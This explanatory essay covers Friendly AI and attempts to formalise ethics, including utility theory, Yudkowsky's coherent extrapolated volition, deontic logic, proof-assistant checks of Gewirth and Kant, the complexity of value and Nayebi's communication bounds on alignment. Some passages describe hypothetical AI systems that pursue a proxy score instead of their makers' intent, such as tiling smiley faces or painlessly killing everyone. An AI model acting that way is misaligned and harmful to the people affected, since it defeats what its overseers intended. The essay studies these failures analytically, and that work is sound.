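# Friendly AI and the formalisation of ethics: what a mathematical theory of morality would require

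## What was claimed about formalising ethics for Friendly AI?

Friendly AI means an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for human beings, and also the study of how to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to any system able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He called such a system "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. He did not specify its internal design, but he ruled out designs that work only while the machine is unintelligent or misinformed, because he thought AI might quickly surpass human intelligence and keep improving.

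Over the following decade, the term became associated with a stronger idea, that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, needs an exact statement of what humans value. On this view, nobody can write that statement until scientists have explained how people decide and judge, and mathematicians have built tools that do not yet exist. Ethics would have to become something like a branch of applied mathematics within a limited time. The idea makes most sense given a particular picture of AI that comes from economics and decision theory.

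### Goals as numbers

In that picture, an AI has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Because an act's outcome is rarely certain, the AI calculates each act's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability given that act and adding up the results. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot is carrying medicine to a remote clinic. Its programmers score delivery today at 10, delivery tomorrow at 6 and no delivery at 0. The mountain road gets the medicine there today with probability 0.7; otherwise the medicine is lost. The valley road is safe but takes until tomorrow. The mountain road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the valley road has 6, so the robot takes the mountain road. If the programmers instead score a lost delivery at −10, perhaps because the clinic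 has no other stock, the mountain road's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and the robot takes the valley road. Changing one score reverses the robot's choice, even though its information about the roads is the same.

The usual warrant for thinking of agents this way is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, and it has four axioms:

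- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

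An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ) > *q*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *q*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

where the *p*s are L's probabilities for the outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the *q*s are M's. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

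The theorem concerns only consistency, so an agent that wants nothing but paperclips can satisfy its axioms as well as a benevolent one can. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that humans violate the axioms, citing experiments in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The proof assumes consistent preferences, which humanity has not shown. Some advocates of Friendly AI therefore read too much into the theorem when they took it as a hint that there is a formally stated goal that humanity most prefers.

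A utility function does not have to be short. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky regretted calling an AI's target its "supergoal". He had meant only the goal from which its lesser goals derive, but some readers looked for a single ultimate rule behind all of ethics.

### Three things called a theory of morality

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties in the legislature, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer, though the inhabitants choose their party by family tradition as much as by traffic statistics.

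A *description* of morality on that planet would explain how a Dexter comes to find left-hand driving wicked, through upbringing, loyalties, beliefs about collisions and ultimately brain processes. This description could be complete and correct without settling which side anyone ought to drive on. A *theory of what is right* would settle that, for instance with the rule that people should drive on whichever side results in the fewest deaths. It can use ordinary words because its readers already know what counts as an accident.

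A machine that runs traffic needs a *formal specification*, which defines its goal in mathematics or code with no undefined moral words. Someone has to define an accident in terms of the quantities the machine tracks, decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and decide whether clearing every car off the roads would count as success. The machine's model of the world may contain positions and velocities but nothing that corresponds to a person. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things that human values refer to inside such a model.

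Metaethics, another separate study, deals with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. One metaethical question is whether a Dexter who calls left-hand driving wrong is stating a fact or expressing an attitude.

Those who call for formalised ethics want the specification, but they disagree about whether to reach it through a description of moral judgement or a theory of right. They must also decide what to specify. One common answer is that human values come down to human preferences, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces to rational choice theory, the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets. A smoker who asks a household robot for a cigarette has given an instruction and shown a preference. The request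 conflicts with his interest in a longer life, and he may value his independence above both. The target of the best-known proposal for Friendly AI does not exactly match any of these four.

### The proposal of 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided Friendly AI into three tasks. The first is to keep a well-specified goal intact while the system rewrites its own code, which Yudkowsky then thought relatively straightforward in theory. The second is to choose something nice for the machine to do. The third is to design a framework for goals that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He called the third task the hard part, since an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) addresses only the second task. Yudkowsky said bluntly that he was stating what he wanted and offering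 no method for building it.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who gave him box A would obey him without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same reasoning to all of humanity and to everything people do not know. This step from what a person values now to what they would value after better information and reflection is called idealisation, which Yudkowsky called extrapolation.

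Yudkowsky put the definition in what he called poetic terms, beginning with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers the better plan a person would have found with another week to think. The next condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", is harder. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he also has a sincere and growing wish to be someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. The condition that we "had grown up farther together" brings in everyone else, since people shape one another's values.

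The remaining clauses concern how to handle the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. If the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open. When wishes conflict, their strength and clarity count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The extrapolation should draw only on desires that people would want it to use, and the extrapolation may rewrite its own rules.

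Yudkowsky also named three quantities to watch. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in someone who would turn down a banana tomorrow but would also complain about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He called these measures ad hoc. Later in the document, he also demoted his rules about how much action a given level of agreement should permit, because they might make the first version too hard to replace.

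CEV is a proposal for the goal of a superintelligence, but it specifies very little ethics. Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main purpose is to find out what procedure humanity would want in its place. This approach of specifying a procedure for finding the right goal, instead of the goal itself, later became known as indirect normativity.

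Under this approach, the starting procedure must be "well-defined in an engineering sense", but its content may be wrong, within limits. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time". He considered a further check by a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. He also assumed that an already generally intelligent AI would do the extrapolating, using a full readout of people's brains or something rougher. He thought anyone who tried to write the extrapolation as an ordinary computer program would be far beyond hopeless. Even so, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, MIRI's research agenda included making CEV precise enough to serve as a formal program specification.

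### Porter's recipe

Mitchell Porter, a regular participant in online debates about Friendly AI, thought that human researchers should do this work themselves, by ordinary science. In 2010 and again in 2012, he proposed using neuroscience to find out how people actually choose, idealising that way of choosing by its own standards, and then building an AI with the result as its goal.

Porter wanted neuroscience to produce a decision algorithm, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them, rather than physical states. This had to be the algorithm the brain actually runs, regardless of what the person believes about their own values.

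Porter's proposal is distinctive in idealising a decision procedure by its own standards. Reflective equilibrium is the philosophers' term for the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit one another after rounds of adjustment. Porter did not want a theorist to decide by intuition which adjustments are improvements. He wanted the standards to come from the same study of the brain as the decision procedure, so a creature built differently might properly improve itself in a different way. He saw that this could lead to a regress, because the method for extracting the standards could also take several forms, and he left it to the research programme to discover where the levels stop. He acknowledged that carrying out the idealisation would take a "reflective" decision theory, for agents that alter their own way of deciding, and that no such theory existed.

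The earlier version of Porter's recipe had neuroscientists uncovering human metaethics, and a critic asked why an AI would need to know whether moral sentences state facts or issue commands. Porter answered that he meant the innate machinery people use to think about moral questions, so he wanted a description of that machinery. The recipe then derives a goal from that description through idealisation, and no one supplies a separate theory of right.

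To make the plan look like normal science, Porter scaled it down to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers would first work out the worm's utility function or decision procedure. They would then choose a social welfare function, a rule that turns many individuals' preferences into one ranking or utility function, and build the worm-friendly AI. Porter granted that humans are much harder but saw no difference in kind. The example is less reassuring than he intended, because a worm has no evident opinion about what it ought to want, and so the worm version leaves out idealisation, which presents most of the philosophical difficulty.

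He expected the human version to take perhaps a generation of work in several disciplines, and he dismissed proposals to give the job to simulated human thinkers. Muehlhauser and Helm sketched a similar division of labour in 2012. Neuroscientists would work out how the brain encodes values, philosophers and mathematicians would devise algorithms for extrapolating them, economists and AI researchers would extract preferences from behaviour and brain activity, and decision theorists would develop the missing reflective theory.

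### Four propositions

Together, these writings suggest one long argument, though none contains all of it. The argument rests on four propositions, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

1. The goal of a superintelligent AI must be exact: it needs a formal specification.
2. Writing an exact goal requires a finished cognitive science, that is, a finished account of the mind from psychology, neuroscience and their neighbours.
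3. Writing it also requires new mathematics.
4. The science and the mathematics must both be in place before anyone builds the machine.

The claim with the clearest advocates is that a machine's goals must be defined exactly. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and then enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles its owner supplies. The genie is dangerous because it has enormous power but recognises only precise rules, with no common sense to fill the gaps. They expected a superintelligent machine to resemble it, and concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe". They also quoted the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who hold that there can be "no vagueness in the programming of a machine". But any running program is exact, including a neural network made of billions of numbers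 in which nobody can find a definition of harm, so this remark doesn't show that *people* must write the exact definition. That contested claim depends on real machines being as literal as the genie. The belief persists in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes an alternative to CEV. The paper relies on AIs to learn human values, but still holds that they need at least a definition of "human values".

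The record is weaker for cognitive science. The phrase "completed cognitive science" does not appear in the CEV document, Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, or Porter's statements of his recipe. Porter comes nearest in substance, since his goal is an idealised version of the real human decision procedure, and somebody must find that procedure first. Muehlhauser and Helm asked neuroscientists for further progress but specified no endpoint. Yudkowsky asked for even less: "Perfect modeling is not required, only enough to satisfice", by which he meant enough to reach an acceptable answer. In his scheme the AI learns the psychology, so an exact goal would not require a finished cognitive science. The goal could consist of a pointer to human minds plus a procedure for extrapolating them, and the people who wrote it might know rather little about how those minds work.

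Everyone in this group agreed that much of the mathematics remained to be done. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the technical side needed "actual math", and Muehlhauser later judged that formalising the open problems would probably require new mathematics. In their early statements, they seldom distinguished between missing theorems in an existing field and a missing field, though these are very different obstacles.

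Writers differed most on how strictly ethical theory had to come before building AI. Hibbard (2014) opened *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with the prospect of equations that define the behaviour of future AI systems before anyone builds them. Muehlhauser and Helm set a looser deadline, before the AI "self-improves beyond our capacity to control it", which allows for a good deal of building first. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, two AI researchers who doubted the whole approach, wanted working systems and ethical theory to develop side by side. The strict version depends on the further assumption that once a capable machine exists, there will be no time left to correct its goal. Porter was confident that a research community would have a draft of the right values, drawn from the study of human nature, before anyone could ask an AI for one. More than a decade later, he wrote that nobody seemed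 to have taken this path.

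## Why not write the moral rules down directly?

Porter's plan would take a generation of neuroscience research. A more direct approach, which doesn't require studying the brain, is to take a moral theory that philosophers have already worked out, translate it into logic, and give the result to the machine. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that tries to build software that can reason about right and wrong, have been attempting this for about twenty years.

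The simplest way to write moral rules down is to list rules about acts, such as "do not harm" and "do not lie". But Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that a machine with a plain rule against harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. A programmer can add an exception for surgery with consent, but that doesn't settle what to do when a patient's family pressured her into consenting, or when a patient is unconscious and cannot consent. The hope in formal ethics is that a few general principles would generate the exceptions, which requires a logic that can handle the word "ought".

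### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. It writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*". The standard system takes ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds three principles:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* brings *q* with it, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
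- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves *p*, then O*p*.

The rule of necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, which looks odd because nobody has a duty to make it true that it is either raining or not raining. *Deontic Logic*, a chapter of an online logic text, suggests reading O*p* as "*p* follows from what the norms in force require". On this reading the rule makes sense, because a logical truth follows from any premises, including the norms.

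In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found that these mild-looking principles fail in an everyday story. Here *g* stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Jones ought to go: O*g*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g* → O¬*t*.
4. He does not go: ¬*g*.

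All four could easily be true together. But K turns line 2 into O*g* → O*t*, and line 1 then gives O*t*, so Jones ought to tell them. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬*t*, which means he ought not to tell them. D rules out having both, so the four sentences contradict one another. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned this way could derive any order once it learned that Jones had stayed at home.

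Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after someone has failed in another duty. Rules about apology, compensation and damage control all have this form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. A moral code for machines would almost certainly need such rules, because it has to cover what to do after something has gone wrong.

The obvious repairs fail. If we drop D, the machine can still derive both O*t* and O¬*t*, and K and necessitation then make everything obligatory. Rewriting line 2 as *g* → O*t* removes the contradiction, but any conditional that begins "if Jones goes" follows trivially from line 4, which says that he does not go, so the new line 2 adds nothing. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) makes it a trivial consequence of line 1.

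José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more elaborate repair in 2002. They write O(*q*/*p*) for "*q* ought to be the case wherever *p* is a fixed fact", and derive two kinds of obligation from it. Ideally, the Jones of the paradox ought to go to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming. Once he has settled on staying at home, his actual obligation is not to tell them that. The two obligations do not clash, because the logic uses a different symbol for each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the system with meeting all nine requirements that Carmo and Jones set for a solution, but objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks no definitive solution has appeared because the paradox combines several problems, including how an "ought" depends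 on context and how to write a conditional one, and each needs its own solution.

Logicians can therefore block the contradiction, but they have to choose among rival logics to do so, and computers can help them choose. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first deontic logic in 1926. His principles looked reasonable but implied that whatever happens ought to happen. In 2011, researchers in what they call computational metaethics combined Mally's principles with seven alternative logics and ran theorem provers on each combination. A logic failed if it allowed a proof that everything that happens is obligatory, that everything obligatory happens, or that a duty to do one of two things always includes a duty to do a particular one of them. It also failed if it did not yield D. Some of the proofs took several hours. Only one logic, KR, passed, and it is undecidable, meaning that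 no program can be guaranteed to settle every question posed in it. People, not the provers, had decided beforehand which theorems were undesirable.

### Moral arguments that a computer has checked

Given a workable logic, one can try to formalise a whole moral theory. The most ambitious attempt concerns the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts must accept a moral principle or contradict themselves. He put the argument in the first person. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as good too. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with them, which means I have a right to them. Nothing in this reasoning depends on who I am, so every agent has the same right. Gewirth called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency.

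If the argument works, a rational machine that recognised itself and human beings as agents could not reject the principle without contradicting itself. Kornai suggested in 2014 that this could serve as a mathematical safeguard on advanced AI. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, took a first step towards assessing the idea by translating Gewirth's argument into Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof and can find some steps itself. They used Carmo and Jones's logic, extended to handle words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker.

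Isabelle verified the finished proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. It could do so only because the two researchers had added premises that Gewirth's original argument lacked:

- If something is possible, and is necessarily good from an agent's standpoint, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. (Gewirth had relied on the more familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".)
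- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is no longer possible.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the general toolkit behind this work, calls the problems found by the software minor. They are minor to a logician, since one line of code fixes each. But much of the argument's moral force depends on the added premise about goodness. That premise takes the reader from "I need my freedom" to "my freedom ought to exist", and an egoist can accept the first and deny the second. Isabelle accepts the premise about interference like any other, although it has a strange consequence. Read from right to left, it counts every loss of well-being as the result of interference by some individual, even when the cause is an earthquake or a hereditary disease.

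A proof checker certifies that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true. On Yudkowsky's imaginary planet, a Dexter could enter the axiom that driving on the right is wicked, and Isabelle would verify that the Sinisters ought to change sides. Proof assistants can also check that axioms don't contradict one another by looking for a situation in which they all hold. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found one for Gewirth's theory, but it contains only one individual, so nobody in it can wrong anyone else.

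Mathematicians can live with this limitation because they rarely dispute the axioms of arithmetic. Disputes in ethics are largely about the axioms, and logic can't remove the need for them. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adopts the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the gap between "is" and "ought", which holds that no valid argument leads from premises without moral content to a moral conclusion. If that is right, every valid proof of a duty has a moral premise. Gewirth hoped to start from non-moral facts about agency alone, but the formal version of his argument has a moral premise in its axiom about goodness, which contains the symbol O. An opponent can therefore use the formalisation to see exactly which line to reject, though its authors may not have intended this.

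Other researchers have tried Immanuel Kant's ethics, which looks well suited to a machine because its central rule names no particular act. Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that they can also will to become a universal law. In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Singh added the formula as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle. Singh then listed properties that Kant's ethics ought to have and used Isabelle to look for a proof or a counterexample for each. This system did better on the tests than two earlier formalisations. The tests measure faithfulness to Kant. Singh does not argue that Kant was right, only that his theory is the most natural one to automate.

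Olson went further in 2026 with a logic in which a maxim joins an act to a purpose. Suppose Karli wants money to travel and is considering borrowing it from Jan with a promise she does not intend to keep. The logic replaces the names with variables to produce a universal law that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. The act is permissible if and only if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where that law held. In such a world nobody would believe Karli's promise, so she would not get the money, and the promise is therefore wrong. The machine derives this result without a built-in rule against lying.

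This test gives odd results in other cases too. Suppose Karli arrives at a shop an hour before it opens to be first in the queue. If everyone with that purpose came an hour early, she would no longer be first, so the test forbids a harmless act. A philosopher might reply that Karli's real purpose is to buy something before it sells out, or that her maxim should mention how many other customers there are, but then the verdict depends on how somebody chose to describe the act. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could tailor them to get the answer they want.

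The logic also needs facts. Someone has to tell Olson's machine that people stop believing promises in a world full of false ones. Kim and colleagues base their whole approach on separating principles from facts. In their scheme, a formal principle turns a plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A" into a test proposition, and the plan is ethical only if that proposition is true. Machine learning can help establish whether it is true, but they do not let it supply any of the principles. This keeps "is" distinct from "ought", but the designers still have to choose the principles.

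### How long is a description of human values?

Even with the logic in order, there may be no short set of principles that matches what people care about. Yudkowsky has long held that there is none, a claim known as the complexity of value. He states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. For an object *x* and a fixed programming language,

*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*.

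The first million digits of π have low complexity because a few lines of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because a program that prints it must include nearly the whole list. The thesis is that human values are more like the coin tosses in that no compact formula generates them, and that a formula that leaves out one component, such as people's dislike of endless repetition, may describe a future nobody would want.

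Muehlhauser and Helm supported this with thought experiments. They imagined a machine like their Golem Genie pursuing each of several well-known moral theories.

| The machine's goal | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise human pleasure | Alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can |
| Maximise reward signals in any mind | Fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal turned up as high as possible |
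| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly |
| Obey a list of rules | Break one when two of them conflict, and act harmfully where none of them applies |

The pleasure example draws on neuroscientists' finding that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with the right tools could add the gloss to whichever experience was easiest to provide. The desire example draws on the observation that people's wishes are inconsistent and conflict with other people's wishes, so changing the wishes may be easier than fulfilling them.

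Muehlhauser and Helm presented these cases as appeals to intuition, and as such they work well. They show that several short goals would be disastrous if an extremely powerful and literal machine pursued them, but not that every short goal would be. Nobody could close that gap with a proof. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent formal system there is some length L such that the system cannot prove of any particular object that its shortest program is longer than L. A critic could refute the complexity thesis by producing a short program that captures human values, but its supporters can only point to how often short theories have failed. That is decent evidence, given how long philosophers have been trying, though the theories in the table were mostly attempts to say what is right, and nobody designed them as goals for a powerful machine.

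A second difficulty is that a long object can have a very short description for someone who already has the right materials. Mathematicians write *K*(*x*|*y*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. A million coin tosses take about a million bits to describe from scratch, but hardly any if *y* is a book that records the results, because the program only has to specify where they are. Human values might likewise need a very long description in isolation but a fairly short one given access to human brains or a library of human writing. CEV relied on something like this. The complexity of value is therefore a strong argument against programmers typing out human values by hand, but a much weaker one against a goal that refers the machine to people, though making that goal refer to the right thing remains a problem.

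Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard argued about that problem for years. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Yudkowsky raised the objection about tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser at least as discerning as a human, and that no human would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person.

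In 2008, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused what a machine can understand with what it aims at. A set of photographs of smiling and unsmiling people fits the concept "a person is happy", but also "this shape is present" and many others. Nothing in the set shows which concept is meant, because nobody thought to include a molecular smiley face labelled "not happy". A superintelligence might know which concept its makers had in mind and still pursue whatever its recogniser scored most highly.

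Hibbard was right that recognition would become very good. Current AI systems easily distinguish a person from a drawing of a face. But a recogniser that does well on ordinary scenes may still give its highest score to something bizarre, and a powerful system that searches for high scores is likely to find it. A better recogniser makes fewer such errors, but neither man could calculate how few would be few enough. The dispute also depends less on Kolmogorov complexity than people on both sides tended to assume. The same problem would arise even if "a person is happy" had a very short definition, so long as the training examples failed to single it out.

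### Predicting some values from others

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. His paper *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* begins with a problem for any machine that learns values by watching what people do. People care about far more things than their behaviour reveals. He would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want one in the bedroom either. He can predict this because he assumes that the cousin values health and an intact body, and a scorpion threatens both.

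On this view values generate one another, since people want many things only because those things lead to others. de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value *V* of an outcome *o* that may affect further outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ).

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. The impact of *o* on *x* is the expected value of how things turn out with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus the same quantity if *o* does not happen.

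His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccine's impact is 0.04 × (−100) − 0.10 × (−100) = 6. If a sore arm makes the vaccination itself worth −1, its total value to her is 5. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to 0 and the total to −1, and she would stay at home. A machine that recorded only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" would get this second case wrong. De Font-Reaulx attributes the mistake to utility functions, which record how much a person values each outcome but not why.

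This is a good answer to one version of the complexity thesis. A machine doesn't need separate entries for scorpions, tarantulas and every unprecedented catastrophe if it can work out that they all threaten things people already want. This also somewhat weakens the argument from long lists of miscellaneous human likes, since many items on those lists derive from others.

But the formula still contains *r*, and nothing in the argument shows that the outcomes people value for their own sake are few or simple. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes free speech, burgers, Liverpool scoring and the preservation of the tiger. Someone who wants tigers to survive even if no human ever sees one again holds a value that cannot be derived from health or comfort. Yudkowsky's thesis was about ends, and it could be true of *r* even if every other value followed from *r* by calculation. The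 scorpion is also an easy case, because almost everyone shares the underlying value. Predicting what a stranger thinks about assisted dying requires knowing how they weigh autonomy against the sanctity of life, and those weights are inputs to the formula.

de Font-Reaulx leaves open the question that Fred's choice of box raised. The formula gives the value that a smoker places on cigarettes while he wrongly thinks them nearly harmless, and with corrected probabilities it gives the value he would place on them if he knew the facts. It does not settle which of the two a machine should act on.

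### The price of many objectives

How much it matters whether people have a dozen basic values or a billion depends partly on how much harder each additional value makes alignment. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves lower bounds on this added difficulty. The paper treats alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some artificial, about *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state in some finite set. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, on every objective, any two of them end up with expected scores no more than ε apart, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

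The assumptions are generous. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and send each other honest messages over a noiseless channel. Even so, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every possible method of communication needs at least

Ω(*M N*² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". The cost rises in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of agents. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that designers should settle on a small set of values instead.

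An earlier version of the proof, Nayebi (2025), gives an explicit lower bound of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for each pair of agents and each objective, in place of the unknown constant. The logarithm appears because stating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε means picking one of about 1/(2ε) intervals, and each bit halves the number of intervals left.

If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each pair adds log₂(0.95/0.02) = log₂ 47.5, or about 5.6 bits, to the bound for each objective. For one person, one AI and a thousand objectives, the bound is 5,600 bits, which is less than a page of text. For a hundred people and one AI, there are 5,050 pairs, and the bound rises to about 28 million bits, or 3.5 megabytes, the size of a photograph. With a million objectives, it would be 3.5 gigabytes. These amounts are all manageable, and large AI models train on far more data.

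The bound becomes impractically large if the number of objectives grows with the number of possible states of the world. A situation with 300 independent yes-or-no features has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. If every state needed its own objective, agreement would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem shows only that some sets of objectives require this many bits, so the claim of intractability also needs the premise that human values break up into that many unrelated pieces. That premise is false if de Font-Reaulx is right that most values follow from a smaller number of others.

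Two of Nayebi's other results are more worrying because they do not depend on having many objectives. One covers methods in which agents must first reconcile their differing beliefs and each message can shift those beliefs only by a limited amount. Under some further conditions, the communication needed then grows in proportion to the number of states, even for a single objective. The other concerns agents with limited computing power that learn about one another by drawing samples. If two agents differ only over an event with a probability of about one in a million, they may need about a million samples to discover the difference. A machine's values matter most in rare and dangerous situations, which were also the difficulty with listing exceptions to "do not harm". Nayebi advises concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would be most serious, since nobody can cover all situations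 evenly.

Nayebi calculates that two agents with a single objective and very loose tolerances (ε = δ = ½) could take around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps to agree, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one method, in which agents with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners closely enough to fool an observer. The method is guaranteed to finish by then, but a much faster one may be possible. With the same tolerances, the general lower bound is log₂(½) = −1 bits, so it requires no communication.

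How much the lower bounds matter in practice therefore depends on how many independent things people value and how much those values vary from person to person. These are questions about human psychology that theorems about communication cannot answer.

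## What would cognitive science have to explain first?

Nearly every question in Porter's plan is one for psychologists, including how many independent things people value. He needs to know how people choose, how they judge one another's choices, and how they decide that some of their own judgements are mistaken. The plan could do without a complete theory of the mind, which would also cover colour vision, balance and the memory for faces.

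### What "completed" could mean

The British neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register.

- The *computational* level is what the register computes and why. It adds prices. Multiplying them would be wrong, because an item that costs nothing should leave the bill unchanged.
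- The *algorithmic* level is how it does so, for instance by adding the digits from right to left and carrying.
- The *hardware* level is the physical machinery, which might be cogs or transistors.

Two registers can compute the same sums by different algorithms, and one algorithm can run on very different hardware.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A although the diamond he wants is in box B. Suppose psychologists had the complete function from Fred's situations to his choices. It would correctly predict that he asks for box A. It would also cover the situation in which somebody tells him where the diamond is, so they could look up what he would choose if he knew. But they could not look up what he would choose if he were more the person he wished he were, because no situation he ever meets will make him that person. To work that out, they would have to change some parts of his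 thinking and hold others fixed, which requires knowing what the parts are. Specifying idealised values therefore requires describing his thinking at the algorithmic level. Hardware matters mainly as evidence about which algorithm the brain runs.

Porter's plan also has to explain why people think some influences on their moral judgments should not count, something most moral psychology leaves out. A juror might dislike the defendant and think she ought to ignore her dislike. A theory of her verdict has to explain how the dislike affects it. Because Porter takes his standards of improvement from the brain, he must also explain why she thinks the dislike should not count.

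### What a worm wants

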